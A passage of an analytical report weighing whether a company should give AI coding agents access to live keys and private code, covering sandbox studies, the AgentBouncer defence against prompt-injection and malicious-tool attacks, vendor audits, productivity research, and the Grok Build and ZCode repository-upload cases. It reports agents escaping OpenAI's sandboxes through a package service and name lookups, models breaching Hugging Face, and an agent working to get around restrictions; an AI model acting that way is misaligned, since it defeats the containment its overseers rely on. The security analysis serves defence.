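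The refund fix would probably need human review under all of these policies, because it changes how the company handles money. The policies differ more on routine work, such as renaming a variable in an internal tool. They only set rules, so they don't show how many harmful changes reviewers would catch.

### What the limits cost

Limits make agents less useful. Davidovich and colleagues at the company Accomplish AI ran twelve pairings of a model and a harness on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark. They compared unrestricted runs with runs under two sets of rules. The milder set only removed administrator rights. The stricter set also applied the network list, made most system files read-only and restricted privileges further.

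Under the stricter rules, all twelve agents solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's solve rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167% as it worked harder to get around the restrictions.

The loss was much smaller on tasks that suited the limits. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the stricter rules, average success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On another 32, the standard solution failed but a different one worked, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The remaining seven required something the rules forbade. An organisation could therefore replay some of its own past fixes inside the limits to see which kinds of work are likely to suffer.

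Removing administrator rights accounted for most of the drop in success. Across the 82 tasks that remained possible, that step lowered the success rate from 72.5% to 66.9%, and the other restrictions lowered it only to 65.1%. A company whose developers already work without administrator rights may lose little by adding the other limits. The limits would probably not hinder the refund fix much, because it needs neither administrator rights nor unusual websites.

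These results come from one set of tasks, with three attempts at each. Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the limits, but not how well the limits stop attacks. Their rules also left files readable, so the rules would not have stopped the agent from reading the live key in `.env`.

### AgentBouncer and limits that adapt to the task

Fixed rules treat an action the same way in every task. Adding a line to the file that configures a user's command line is reasonable if the user asked for a new setting, but suspicious if they asked for a documentation update. Joos and Pradel of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security built AgentBouncer to make that distinction while the agent is running.

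AgentBouncer checks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. The operating system holds each relevant call until AgentBouncer allows or denies it. This can reveal behaviour that isn't visible in the agent's commands. In one test, a tool called `validate_patch` checked a proposed change, as described, but also tried to delete a system password file. A monitor that read only the agent's commands would have seen only an ordinary check. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent then finished its task.

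A typical run involves about 28,000 decisions. A list of 60 general permissions settles almost 97% of them, and AgentBouncer reuses earlier decisions for nearly all the rest. Only about eight go to a language model, which judges whether the action is safe and whether the task needs it. The model must be more certain that an action is safe when the need for it is less obvious.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer against 340 attacks. Each of 85 harmful goals, such as stealing a file or overwriting credentials, was delivered in four ways: through text in the task description, a malicious tool, a script already on the machine, and a poisoned repository. The agent worked on a real software bug during each attack. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.4% to 10.6%. Without an attack, the agent fixed 72.9% of the bugs with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it, and the protection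 added an average of 47 seconds per task. AgentSentinel, an earlier system that preserved the agent's usefulness about as well, let through 33.8% of the attacks, partly because it stopped programs only after they had acted.

Joos and Pradel also removed the language model and denied everything outside the 60 permissions. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8.2% of the bugs, mainly because it could not write to the repository. They use this result to argue that fixed rules do not suit open-ended tasks, though they accept that such rules may be enough for predictable ones. This is weak evidence against ordinary sandboxes, since no sensible team would stop a coding agent from editing the code. Davidovich and colleagues used fixed rules that allowed such edits and hindered the agent far less, although their study included no attacks.

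AgentBouncer also relies on a model for its hardest decisions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advises against this because an attacker may manipulate that model too. The results give some support to this worry. Attacks that planted text in the task description, which the judging model reads, succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for other attacks. Most successful attacks involved actions that did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file.

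The 10.6% figure might be higher against an attacker who had studied AgentBouncer, since the test used the same attacks against every defence. Joos and Pradel evaluated their own system with a single agent, mini-swe-agent, and had not released their code when they published. They also note that AgentBouncer may not stop harmful code that takes effect only when the build pipeline runs it later. An organisation would do better to use something like AgentBouncer inside a container with no secrets than in place of one.

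### Gaps in the boundary

Limits fail if they leave one path open. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* and *Tracekit Box*, agents in OpenAI's own training and test runs got out in 2026 through a shared package service and name lookups, which the network restrictions had not blocked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* correctly argues that such failures show poor implementation and do not prove that containment is impossible. A payments company has fewer security specialists than OpenAI to get the implementation right, but its agent is only fixing a rounding error, with the model's usual safeguards switched on.

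When a company checks its own boundary, its staff will find only the escape routes they think to try, so it would be sensible to have an outside tester attack it. This should be easier to arrange than a test of the agent, because the company owns the boundary and needs nobody's permission to test it.

An organisation that relies on a vendor's own sandbox still has to place some trust in the vendor, which the limits were meant to replace. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, rated Codex's built-in isolation the most serious as of July 2026 and found no built-in isolation in Mistral Vibe. Claude Code's sandbox uses isolation tools that Anthropic did not invent, but Anthropic's code controls how they are used. Outsiders have found flaws in vendors' harnesses, so an organisation is safer with a container or virtual machine that its own staff configure.

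Developers doing useful work will also ask for looser limits. One might ask for access to another web address, then for a tool server that reads the live database because a bug can't be reproduced with synthetic data. Each request may be reasonable, but after a year the agent could have most of the access it had on the laptop. AWS warns that teams will find ways around checks that cause too much friction, so refusing every request isn't a solution either. Exceptions could expire after a week unless someone renews them, but the company would still have to decide which ones are worth the risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes choosing the right permissions for a changing task as an open research problem.

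This pressure will be greatest on live systems. An agent can't repair a production database during an outage without access to it, and people who favour limits would mostly have to refuse that access, much as people who favour waiting would. The two groups differ more over what would change their minds. Supporters of limits would grant access once they could contain the possible damage, whether or not the agent had passed an independent test.

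The hardest problem for this approach is that the vendor may collect more data than it needs. Joos and Pradel assume that the model provider will not misuse what it receives. The company can keep secrets and real customer records out of the container, but the agent needs access to the code it fixes, and a sandbox can't control how long the vendor keeps that code.

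## The case for adopting now on vendors' assurances

A contract can at least set terms for what a vendor does with the code it receives. People who favour adopting now think those terms, and the audits behind them, are enough. The payments company already keeps its repository on a hosting service and its database with a cloud supplier. It probably tested neither, and signed after reading the contracts and the auditors' reports. On this view, a coding agent's vendor is one more supplier, and it would risk lawsuits and losing its business customers if it broke its promises.

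Supporters of adopting now can accept that agents will sometimes leak data or break things. They argue that the gains outweigh those losses, and that attackers will use the same tools whatever the company decides. They can also point out that nobody has committed to running the independent test a cautious company would wait for, and that containers and restricted networks make agents less useful.

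### What developers gain

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a company. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set out to double the number of pull requests (sets of changes that developers submit for review before they join the main code) its engineers merged each month. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of when each developer used Cursor or Claude Code.

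The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to developers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate was an increase of 46%. The pull requests also became larger, so the gain doesn't seem to come just from developers splitting up their work. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of it.

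The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, partly because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The researchers' basic model puts the average effect of adoption at 42%. Two methods designed for staggered adoption put it at 14% and 18%, and neither of these estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They also treat their results as an upper bound, because the company placed no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories. In repositories that predate 2022, the gain was only 12% and could have been chance, so a payments company with fifteen-year-old code has little reason to expect its output to double.

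*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, using some internal data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared the changes in their weekly output. Commits, the sets of changes that developers save, rose by as much as 180%. Autocomplete accounted for about 40 percentage points of this, agents that work alongside the developer for about 100, and agents that work alone for about 40.

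Releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%. Autocomplete accounted for 10 points of that and interactive agents for 20. The researchers give no figure for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot publish a release themselves. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but barely changed among those who adopted Codex or GitHub's interactive agent, though that may be because Claude Code's users were more skilled. On four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps.

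Other studies of earlier tools found smaller benefits or none. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a gain of 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. In a trial cited by He and colleagues, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools from early 2025.

How much a company loses by waiting depends partly on why the gains grow over time. In a study by He and colleagues, output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and doubled only after about nine months of use, but the researchers could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. If developers improve with practice, a company that waits a year will start to improve a year late. Demirer and colleagues also saw the effect grow among early users of Claude Code, but they attribute this mainly to better models,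 because the effect had levelled off before Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and then rose sharply. If they are right, a late adopter will get much of the benefit at once. Even if practice matters, developers can practise on work that involves no live keys.

Neither study measured security incidents or compared agents that could reach secrets or live systems with agents that could not. An organisation deciding whether to grant sensitive access needs that comparison most. Demirer and colleagues studied only public repositories, so the gains they measured did not require sharing private code with a vendor. They could judge quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads. In the other study, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but they acknowledge that this measure would miss many defects and incidents.

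The gains in He and colleagues' study also came with weaker human oversight. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. To get the full gain and still have a person read every change, a company would probably have to move staff into review. Demirer similarly advises companies, in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, to shift resources to the later stages of development.

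### Defenders and attackers

Attackers don't wait for anyone to verify the models they use. During the July test in which OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, the models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI was running, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. An attacker with a comparable model could look for similar flaws in the payments company's systems. The company has the advantage of holding the source code, but its agent can use the code only if the company gives it access. The agency thinks agents could become "a powerful force multiplier" for defenders. A company that keeps agents away from its code may become less secure, because attackers have more time to find flaws that its own agent would have found.

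This is a good reason to let an agent search the code, but that work seldom needs live credentials. A patch also doesn't protect anyone until the company releases it, and Demirer and colleagues found much smaller gains at that stage. An agent that could deploy its own patches might speed up releases, but the company would have to let it change a live payment system before anyone had checked the change.

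Live access is easiest to justify during an attack, when an agent might need to read production logs and change settings within minutes. The Australian agency is more cautious and wants organisations to validate third-party tools before deploying them and to keep human approval for high-impact actions.

### What each assurance covers

Vendors offer several kinds of assurance, and most of them concern how the vendor handles data rather than how the agent behaves.

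| Assurance | Who examines what | Period | What the agent sends | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The term itself provides for no outside examination | While the term applies | Limits what the vendor stores, not what it receives | Not covered |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An independent auditor examines the vendor's controls | A stated period in the past | Covers handling after the data arrives | Not usually covered |
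| ISO certificate | An independent auditor examines how the vendor manages security or privacy | Usually three years, with yearly audits | Covers handling after the data arrives | Not usually covered |
| Government cloud authorisation | Assessors and officials examine a cloud service | Before approval, with continuing checks | Covers handling inside the authorised service | Not usually covered |
| System card | The vendor's staff and invited outsiders test a model | Mostly before release | Seldom covered | Covered by the tests the vendor chose |
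| Bug bounty | Outsiders look for flaws under the vendor's rules | While the programme runs | Covered if the rules allow it | Covered if the rules allow it |

Zero data retention most directly addresses the problem that sandboxes leave open. For Claude Code, Anthropic applies it to the prompts and responses exchanged between the tool and the model. It covers only sessions that log in through an organisation for which Anthropic has enabled it, so a developer who signs in with a personal account is not covered. A company can restrict logins to prevent this. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists further exclusions, including Managed Agents, a hosted service that keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. If Anthropic flags a session for breaking its usage policy, it may keep the contents for up to two years.

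If a commercial customer doesn't have zero retention, Anthropic normally keeps its data for 30 days and doesn't train models on it unless the customer agrees. But if a developer uses the `/feedback` command to report a problem, Claude Code sends the whole conversation, including code, to Anthropic, which keeps it for five years.

Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and its successors, are a larger exception. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept each of these models' prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The company says it does this because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as when an attacker tries hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. It also says that its staff cannot read the stored text by default, only a few approved reviewers can see flagged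 material, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

Customers with zero retention keep it for Anthropic's other models but must turn retention on to use these models. A company that wants one of them to search its code for flaws must therefore let the vendor, or the cloud platform the company uses, store the code the model reads. OpenAI is trying to avoid this trade-off. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI is previewing a system that would support zero retention while still monitoring for risky activity.

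Even with no exceptions, zero retention would only be a promise about storage that customers cannot check. It also wouldn't limit how much data the agent collects, which is the more important question about the privacy settings of xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report can give a customer some reason to believe such promises. An independent auditor checks whether the vendor's controls, such as limits on who can open stored data, worked over a stated period. OpenAI says its report covers controls for security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists Codex as covered by that report and by two ISO certificates, 27001 for information security and 27701 for privacy.

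OpenAI counts a product as within scope if the assessed controls cover it, whether or not anyone has attacked the product itself. *Codex CLI in Regulated Environments* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that OpenAI's certificates cover its infrastructure but not the behaviour of programs on the customer's systems. The customer's auditor has to consider how the customer uses Codex on those systems.

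Audit reports can also be old. Another post on the same blog, *Codex Enterprise Compliance* (2026), says that in April 2026 OpenAI's most recent SOC 2 report covered January to June 2025. If so, a company that bought Codex that month relied on evidence at least nine months old, and vendors change their agents far more often than every nine months. OpenAI may have a newer report by now, and it provides the report on request, so before signing, a buyer can check the dates and any failures the auditor recorded.

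Government authorisation is harder to obtain. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, sets three levels according to how much harm a breach could do. In a recap of one phase of a newer approval process, FedRAMP mentions that assessors reviewed the code providers use to check their own controls. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, which lets other programs use its models, had reached the Moderate level. Anthropic began offering Claude Code to US government users in July, as a public beta inside an environment authorised at the High level, according to Enterprise DNA (2026).

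An authorised service may differ from the one a private company buys. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the web version of ChatGPT is limited to ordinary chat, and API users must send requests to a special government address. OpenAI's July list gives FedRAMP status to its government versions of ChatGPT and the API. It has no separate entry for Codex, although the help page also describes the desktop app formerly called Codex. If the payments company used the normal commercial service, the authorisation would be some evidence of OpenAI's general competence but would not cover the service it was using.

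System cards and bug bounties provide more evidence about how the agent behaves. A system card is a report that a vendor publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran or commissioned. These may include prompt injection attempts, but the vendor chooses the tests and writes the report.

In a bug bounty, a vendor pays outsiders who report flaws. Bounties are the closest of these assurances to an independent test, because the outsiders bring their own ideas and can keep looking after release. The vendor still decides which flaws qualify and how much to publish, and it may pay for several related flaws without fixing the weakness behind them. A month without reports could mean that the agent is secure or that few people looked.

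### The comparison with cloud suppliers

Supporters of adopting now are right that companies already rely on vendors' assurances. A company that keeps private code on a hosting service trusts that service's staff, servers and contract, and an agent vendor often receives only part of the same code. An auditor can examine how a model vendor restricts access to stored data and deletes it, much as they would with any other cloud supplier. Using an agent vendor adds another place from which code could leak, but companies regularly take on new suppliers.

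The comparison is much weaker for how the software handles the text it reads. The wording of a customer's complaint cannot make an ordinary database issue a refund unless a programmer has mistakenly let the text run as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the text separately from the command. But an agent that reads the same complaint might follow instructions in it, as AWS, itself a cloud supplier, acknowledges.

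AWS therefore leaves much of the protection to the customer. It recommends using one agent for trusted actions and another, with read access only, for material from outsiders. It also says each tool server should have its own narrow credential instead of the developer's, and warns against a Kiro setting that approves every tool call automatically.

Ordinary cloud services also require customers to set permissions, and some customers have exposed data by setting them badly. But someone who understands those permissions can usually predict what the service will do. An agent's permissions show only what it could do, and an attacker might get it to do anything they allow.

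A supporter might reply that companies trust new accountants without an independent test, even though employees read messages from strangers and sometimes fall for fraudulent ones. This is a fair point, but companies reduce this risk by limiting what one employee can do, for example by requiring a second signature on large payments. The comparison is a better argument for enforcing limits on agents than for giving them full access on a vendor's assurances.

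### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that giving an agent full access to its systems would gain the payments company $25,000 a month, and that a serious incident would cost it $2 million. The company would come out ahead only if full access raised the monthly risk of an incident by less than 1.25 percentage points ($25,000 divided by $2 million), or roughly one extra incident every seven years. The vendor's assurances would have to be reliable enough to establish that the added risk is below that limit.

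But this counts gains that the company could have had without giving the agent sensitive access. Suppose an agent with no live keys or customer data would deliver 70% of the gain, or $17,500 a month. Sensitive access would then add only $7,500 a month, which justifies at most 0.375 percentage points of extra risk a month, or about one extra incident in 22 years.

The right share will differ between companies. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, agents under the stricter rules kept about nine-tenths of their success rate on the tasks that remained possible. This suggests that 70% is not absurdly high, but those rules left secrets readable, and success on benchmark tasks does not measure financial gain. A team that mostly repairs live databases might get almost nothing from an agent without sensitive access, so nearly the full 1.25 points would apply.

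It would take a lot of experience to show that the risk was low enough. If 800 similar companies each gave an agent this access for a month and none had an incident, they could be about 95% confident that the monthly risk was below 0.375%, but only if they were sure they had noticed every leak. None of the assurances described above includes a count like this, so the company would be relying on its own judgement of the vendor.

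The calculation also treats a $2 million loss as eighty times as bad as a $25,000 one. A small company that would go bankrupt from the larger loss should accept less risk than the calculation implies. A contract might shift some of the loss to the vendor, but suppliers commonly cap what they will pay. AWS, for instance, describes the indemnity it gives Kiro subscribers as covering intellectual property, which would not help with leaked card records or a deleted ledger.

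The payments company can accept more risk with private code that contains no secrets. Suppose a leak of the source code would cost it $200,000, because few outsiders could make use of the code. A gain of $17,500 a month would then justify up to 8.75 percentage points of added risk. Zero retention and a recent audit at least address the relevant danger, a leak from the vendor's own servers, and a vendor that offers both can plausibly keep that risk well below 8.75 points.

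## Does the vendor take more than the task needs?

Contracts and audits rarely limit how much a harness sends to the vendor. In 2026, outsiders found that two coding agents, Grok Build from Elon Musk's xAI and ZCode from the Chinese company Z.ai, packaged entire repositories for upload, whatever the task.

### What Grok Build sent

The evidence on Grok Build comes mainly from *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, by the independent tester cereblab (2026). Cereblab tested version 0.2.93 in July 2026 with an ordinary consumer login.

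An agent encrypts its traffic to the vendor, so someone watching the network can see where the data goes and how much there is, but not what it contains. A tester can read the contents with an intercepting proxy. The tester runs the proxy on the same computer as the agent, sets the computer to trust the proxy's security certificate, and routes the agent's traffic through it. The proxy decrypts each request, records it, encrypts it again and passes it on. Some programs reject substitute certificates, but Grok Build accepted one, so cereblab could log the size and destination of every request and save the contents of those that went to xAI.

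Each file in the test repository held a unique canary, so any canary in the traffic could be traced to one file. When Grok Build read a secrets file containing a fake API key and a fake database password, it sent both values to the model unaltered. It also included them in an archive of the session, which it sent to a separate storage address. Any agent that uses a remote model has to send what it reads, as cereblab concedes, but it doesn't have to store a second copy.

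In the more important test, the prompt told the agent to reply "OK" and not to read or open any files. Grok Build still sent xAI a Git bundle, a single file containing a repository's tracked files and their past versions, and xAI's server accepted it. The tester extracted the bundle from the recorded traffic and cloned it with Git, which produced a working copy of the repository with 47 files and the full history. The copy included a file the agent had never opened, with its canary intact. The same test on a second, unrelated repository gave the same result.

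The tester cereblab ran Grok Build on a 12 GB repository of random files that the agent never read. The program sent 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GiB to storage, about 27,800 times as much, and was still uploading when the tester stopped recording. The model can't have needed those files, because the 192 KB it received was far too little to hold them. Uploads continued even after the account reached its usage limit and xAI's server began refusing requests to the model.

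Grok Build had a privacy switch called "Improve the model", but turning it off did not affect the upload. xAI's server continued to send the program a signal that uploads were enabled.

At the payments company, the bundle would have included the deleted key in the Git history. Git ignores the `.env` file, and The Hacker News, a security news site, writes that the bundle left out ignored files that had never been committed. That fits how Git bundles work, although cereblab did not test an ignored file. The live card key in `.env` would still have reached xAI once the agent read the file.

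### What the Grok Build tests left open

These tests show that xAI received and stored the code, but not that xAI trained a model on it, as cereblab acknowledges. The tests also have smaller gaps. The tester kept the log of only the largest upload, did not try every type of account, and looked for a description of the uploads only in the installation and quick-start material, so xAI may have documented them elsewhere.

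cereblab also had to retract a first conclusion, which was that the large uploads failed and the program then deleted them from the user's disk. A monitor that counted the network traffic of a single process had shown less than 1 MB leaving the machine. But a separate process handled the uploads, and some of the data went straight to Google's storage servers instead of xAI's address. A company that watched only the agent's main process would have made the same mistake and cleared Grok Build.

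A user called wetlink, commenting under the analysis, made the opposite mistake. Wetlink ran an identical copy of the program and found 339 queued uploads in its log, including some from a session that covered a whole home directory. A queued upload may never be sent, so this supports the account of the mechanism more than the claim that data left the machine. Wetlink then wrongly reported that Grok Build ignored two settings meant to stop some of the uploads. The settings worked, but other values on wetlink's machine had overridden them. Both testers corrected themselves in public, but either first result would have misled a buyer who relied on it.

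### How xAI responded

Grok Build stopped uploading repositories on 13 July. According to The Hacker News, cereblab tested the same version six more times and saw no uploads to storage, because xAI's server was now sending a setting that disabled them. A second developer found the same setting on his account. So xAI had made the change without updating the program on users' machines.

Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". In an update on 14 July, cereblab noted that nobody had confirmed the deletion was complete. Customers can't check this themselves, so it makes sense to follow The Hacker News's recommendation and replace any exposed credentials, including those that remain only in old commits.

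xAI also released Grok Build's source code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes its accompanying statement, which includes the claim that "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." This seems to contradict the test of "Improve the model", but it may be literally true. That switch concerned training, and a different setting in a configuration file did block the repository upload, even when wetlink tried to force it. Developers who turned off the switch they could see would have had little reason to look for another.

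The published code gives only partial reassurance. Willison found remnants of the upload code that seemed to be disabled, including a function that now only returns an error. The Hacker News reports that a separate analysis of version 0.2.99 found the upload code still in the program, disabled only by a server setting. If that is right, xAI could have resumed uploads from that version without an update. xAI also published the source as a single commit, so outsiders can't use it to work out when or why the uploads were added. By mid-July, neither The Hacker News nor Willison had seen an explanation from xAI.

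### The archive on ferstar's disk

ZCode is a desktop coding agent from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. A Chinese developer found its uploads while freeing up disk space. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) describes a 313 MB encrypted archive of a commercial project and a status file that recorded 564 failed attempts to upload it.

ferstar took the program apart and worked out how the uploads were meant to work. ZCode requested permission to upload from Z.ai's server, along with a public key, which can lock data but not unlock it. It then compressed and encrypted the project on the user's machine and sent the result directly to storage at Alibaba Cloud. Only Z.ai's server had the private key that could unlock the archive, so neither the developer nor ZCode could open it on the developer's own disk.

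An unencrypted list of its contents named 42,411 files, and Git data made up 86.6% of the total size. Huxiu's *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, explains that ZCode filtered out key files and files over 1 MB but exempted the Git folder. ZCode could therefore have sent a password that someone had committed and later deleted.

According to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026), ferstar found that ZCode still packed the project and tried to upload it with two seemingly relevant settings switched off. One setting controlled only whether Z.ai could train on the data, and the other only whether its server indexed the snapshots it received. ZCode repeated the process before each prompt and after each task, up to 62 times in one session. When the developer deleted the waiting archive, ZCode built a new one within half an hour.

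Some reports have overstated how much data left the machine. *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) makes clear that the 313 MB archive never left the machine, although Stan's earlier article, *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (2026), described it as uploaded. The server did receive a snapshot of a public repository, about 15 KB in size. Huxiu reports that another developer, Feng Ruohang, repeated the investigation on his own computer and found at least one snapshot that the server had marked as received. *China's Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue* (The Indian Express) reports that a company called Chengming Technology accused ZCode of taking six of its workspaces, including database passwords, but withdrew the accusation three days later and said its evidence was wrong.

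The evidence that ZCode was built to upload whole repositories is much better than the evidence that Z.ai obtained many private ones. The Grok Build tests are stronger on this point because cereblab recovered the repository from the traffic.

### Z.ai's explanation and the outside review

Z.ai apologised on the day ferstar published. It blamed a feature called codebase indexing, which supported both restoring earlier versions and generating a "Repo Wiki", an automatically written guide to a project. Z.ai said that generating the wiki could upload repository data, that the feature had been on by default at launch, and that the company destroyed the data as soon as it had generated the pages.

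This accounts for some of the evidence. A server that writes a guide to someone's code must be able to read the code, so it would need the private key. But the wiki doesn't explain why ZCode made a snapshot before every prompt, since most prompts have nothing to do with it. Z.ai now says in its documentation that the wiki does not read Git history, according to DoNews, yet history and other Git data filled most of the archive. Huxiu also points to a ZCode change log entry, dated two days before the story broke, about an improvement to the memory use of "repository snapshot upload". Z.ai later deleted the entry, but engineers were evidently maintaining the upload as a normal feature.

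None of this proves that Z.ai set out to harvest code for training. Huxiu thinks aggressive product decisions and lazy engineering explain the evidence better, because a company that wanted training data would have little use for hundreds of megabytes of cached files. That seems plausible, although the article also notes that a record of how programmers change their code would be valuable for training. The payments company would have to replace its keys whatever the motive.

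On 21 September, Z.ai announced that two organisations had carried out the outside review it had promised. *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源* (杨, 2026) reproduces the full statement. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute affiliated with the industry ministry, found no data in the Alibaba Cloud storage area that ZCode had used. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security firm, found that Z.ai had deleted both the data and the storage area. Both organisations confirmed that version 3.14.0 no longer included the wiki or the process that built and uploaded snapshots.

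This review counts as vendor assurance, because Z.ai invited the reviewers and announced their findings. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reported on 24 September that the full reports were still unpublished. Z.ai had also not disclosed whether anyone had opened or decrypted the data before it was deleted. An empty storage area doesn't rule out earlier access, since someone could have copied the files before they were deleted.

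The evidence that ZCode has stopped uploading is better. Z.ai released the source code with its statement, and ferstar reviewed it and agreed that the upload code was gone, according to Stan. Other developers can check this too, but to be sure about the program people install, they would also need to confirm that it matches the published source or record its traffic. The repository contains only two commits, so it doesn't show how the uploads developed.

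### Training, retention and transmission

In both cases, users turned off a setting that sounded relevant, but the program kept trying to upload their code. An agent needs three separate controls over data, and vendors' privacy settings can easily make them hard to tell apart.

| Control | What it decides | Grok Build | ZCode | Whether a customer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training opt-out | Whether the vendor may train models on code it receives | "Improve the model" switch | A switch for improving the user experience | Not from outside |
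| Retention | Whether and how long the vendor keeps the code | `/privacy` command | Z.ai's promise to destroy uploads after use | Not from outside |
| Transmission | What leaves the customer's machine | xAI's server setting, or a local configuration setting | Z.ai's server, which granted permission for each upload | Yes, by recording the traffic |

A training opt-out would not protect the payments company's leaked card key, which would be just as exposed on a vendor's server. Limits on retention help more, since a thief can't steal a copy that the vendor has already deleted, but someone could still read or copy the code before then. Only a control on what is sent can keep the key from reaching the vendor at all.

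xAI's advice after the discovery shows how easily people could confuse these controls. The company told consumers to run `/privacy`, which it said would turn off retention and delete data already synced. When cereblab tested the command, it turned out to be a retention setting that did not block what the program sent. A developer who had just read that Grok Build was uploading whole repositories could reasonably have taken it for the switch that stopped the uploads.

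xAI also said it never stored code from enterprise teams with zero data retention. This may well be true, and cereblab tested only consumer accounts, so the tests don't contradict it. But it doesn't tell a business customer whether its repositories had left its machines.

### How other coding agents compare

cereblab went on to compare Grok Build with three other tools. The Hacker News reports that Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini sent none while it was idle, but the account hit a usage limit before the test on a realistic task could finish, so the result for Gemini is incomplete.

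This is encouraging for Claude Code and Codex, since a tester who knew what to look for did not find it. But it is one comparison by one person, and in the two known cases, xAI and Z.ai controlled uploads from their servers. Feng's analysis of ZCode, as Huxiu describes it, found that the program checked with the server at every prompt and collected data only if the server allowed the upload. If a vendor had turned uploads on for only some accounts, a tester using any other account would not have seen them. So the comparison is good evidence about the sessions the tester recorded, but weaker evidence about other users' sessions.

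Claude Code did send Anthropic other information that its users did not expect, through the hidden code that preceded Alibaba's ban. Huxiu groups this with the other two cases and describes it as returning location and identity information without users' knowledge. That is broadly right, but it makes the collection sound wider than it was.

The researcher thereallo (2026) examined the program directly. Claude Code normally starts a session by giving the model today's date in a short sentence. The hidden code could change the apostrophe and date format in that sentence while leaving it looking like ordinary English to a person. Anthropic could tell from these changes whether the user was connecting through a gateway (an intermediate server) that appeared to belong to a reseller or a Chinese AI company. The researcher's own machine used no such gateway, so the sentence would have stayed normal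 there. Agentpedia likewise reports that the code added nothing for people who connected to Anthropic directly, and that for everyone else it checked the computer's time zone and compared the gateway's address with about 147 domains and 11 keywords.

Anthropic's engineer had already admitted the experiment, as Malwarebytes also reports. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* cites a Reddit post that traces it to a version released on 2 April. However, these analyses describe a few facts about the user's connection and time zone, not source code or secrets. thereallo called the experiment "not a malicious feature" but a strange way to build one.

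The marker still disclosed more than the refund fix required, and Anthropic had disguised it. A canary would not have exposed it, because the marker contained no file contents. Counting bytes would not have exposed it either, because a different apostrophe barely changes the size of a request. Tests for large uploads can miss small disclosures like this one.

### How far the two cases generalise

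People who distrust vendors can cite xAI and Z.ai, which both offered privacy settings while their programs uploaded, or tried to upload, far more than any task needed. Neither company gave users a clear warning. DoNews found that ZCode's privacy policy mentioned only the text, files and code that users submitted in conversation. Both companies acted after outsiders published the evidence.

This is a good reason to read every vendor's statements narrowly. A promise not to train on customers' code, whether from Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, doesn't show how much code the harness collects. Similarly, auditors could have correctly found that xAI restricted access to its stored data while Grok Build was adding repositories that nobody had meant to share.

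The Grok Build and ZCode cases don't show that other vendors' statements are false. They also can't show how common repository uploads are, because the two tools became well known for uploading repositories. Estimating that would require choosing a set of agents in advance, testing them all the same way and publishing every result. The four-tool comparison is a small step in that direction, and Grok Build was the only tool seen sending a bundle.

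The lack of similar reports about the most popular agents is also some evidence that they don't do the same. Researchers have studied Claude Code closely enough to find an altered apostrophe, so they would probably have noticed if it had been sending gigabytes of code to storage. This evidence is much weaker for an agent that few people have examined, and even in Claude Code the altered apostrophe went unnoticed for months.

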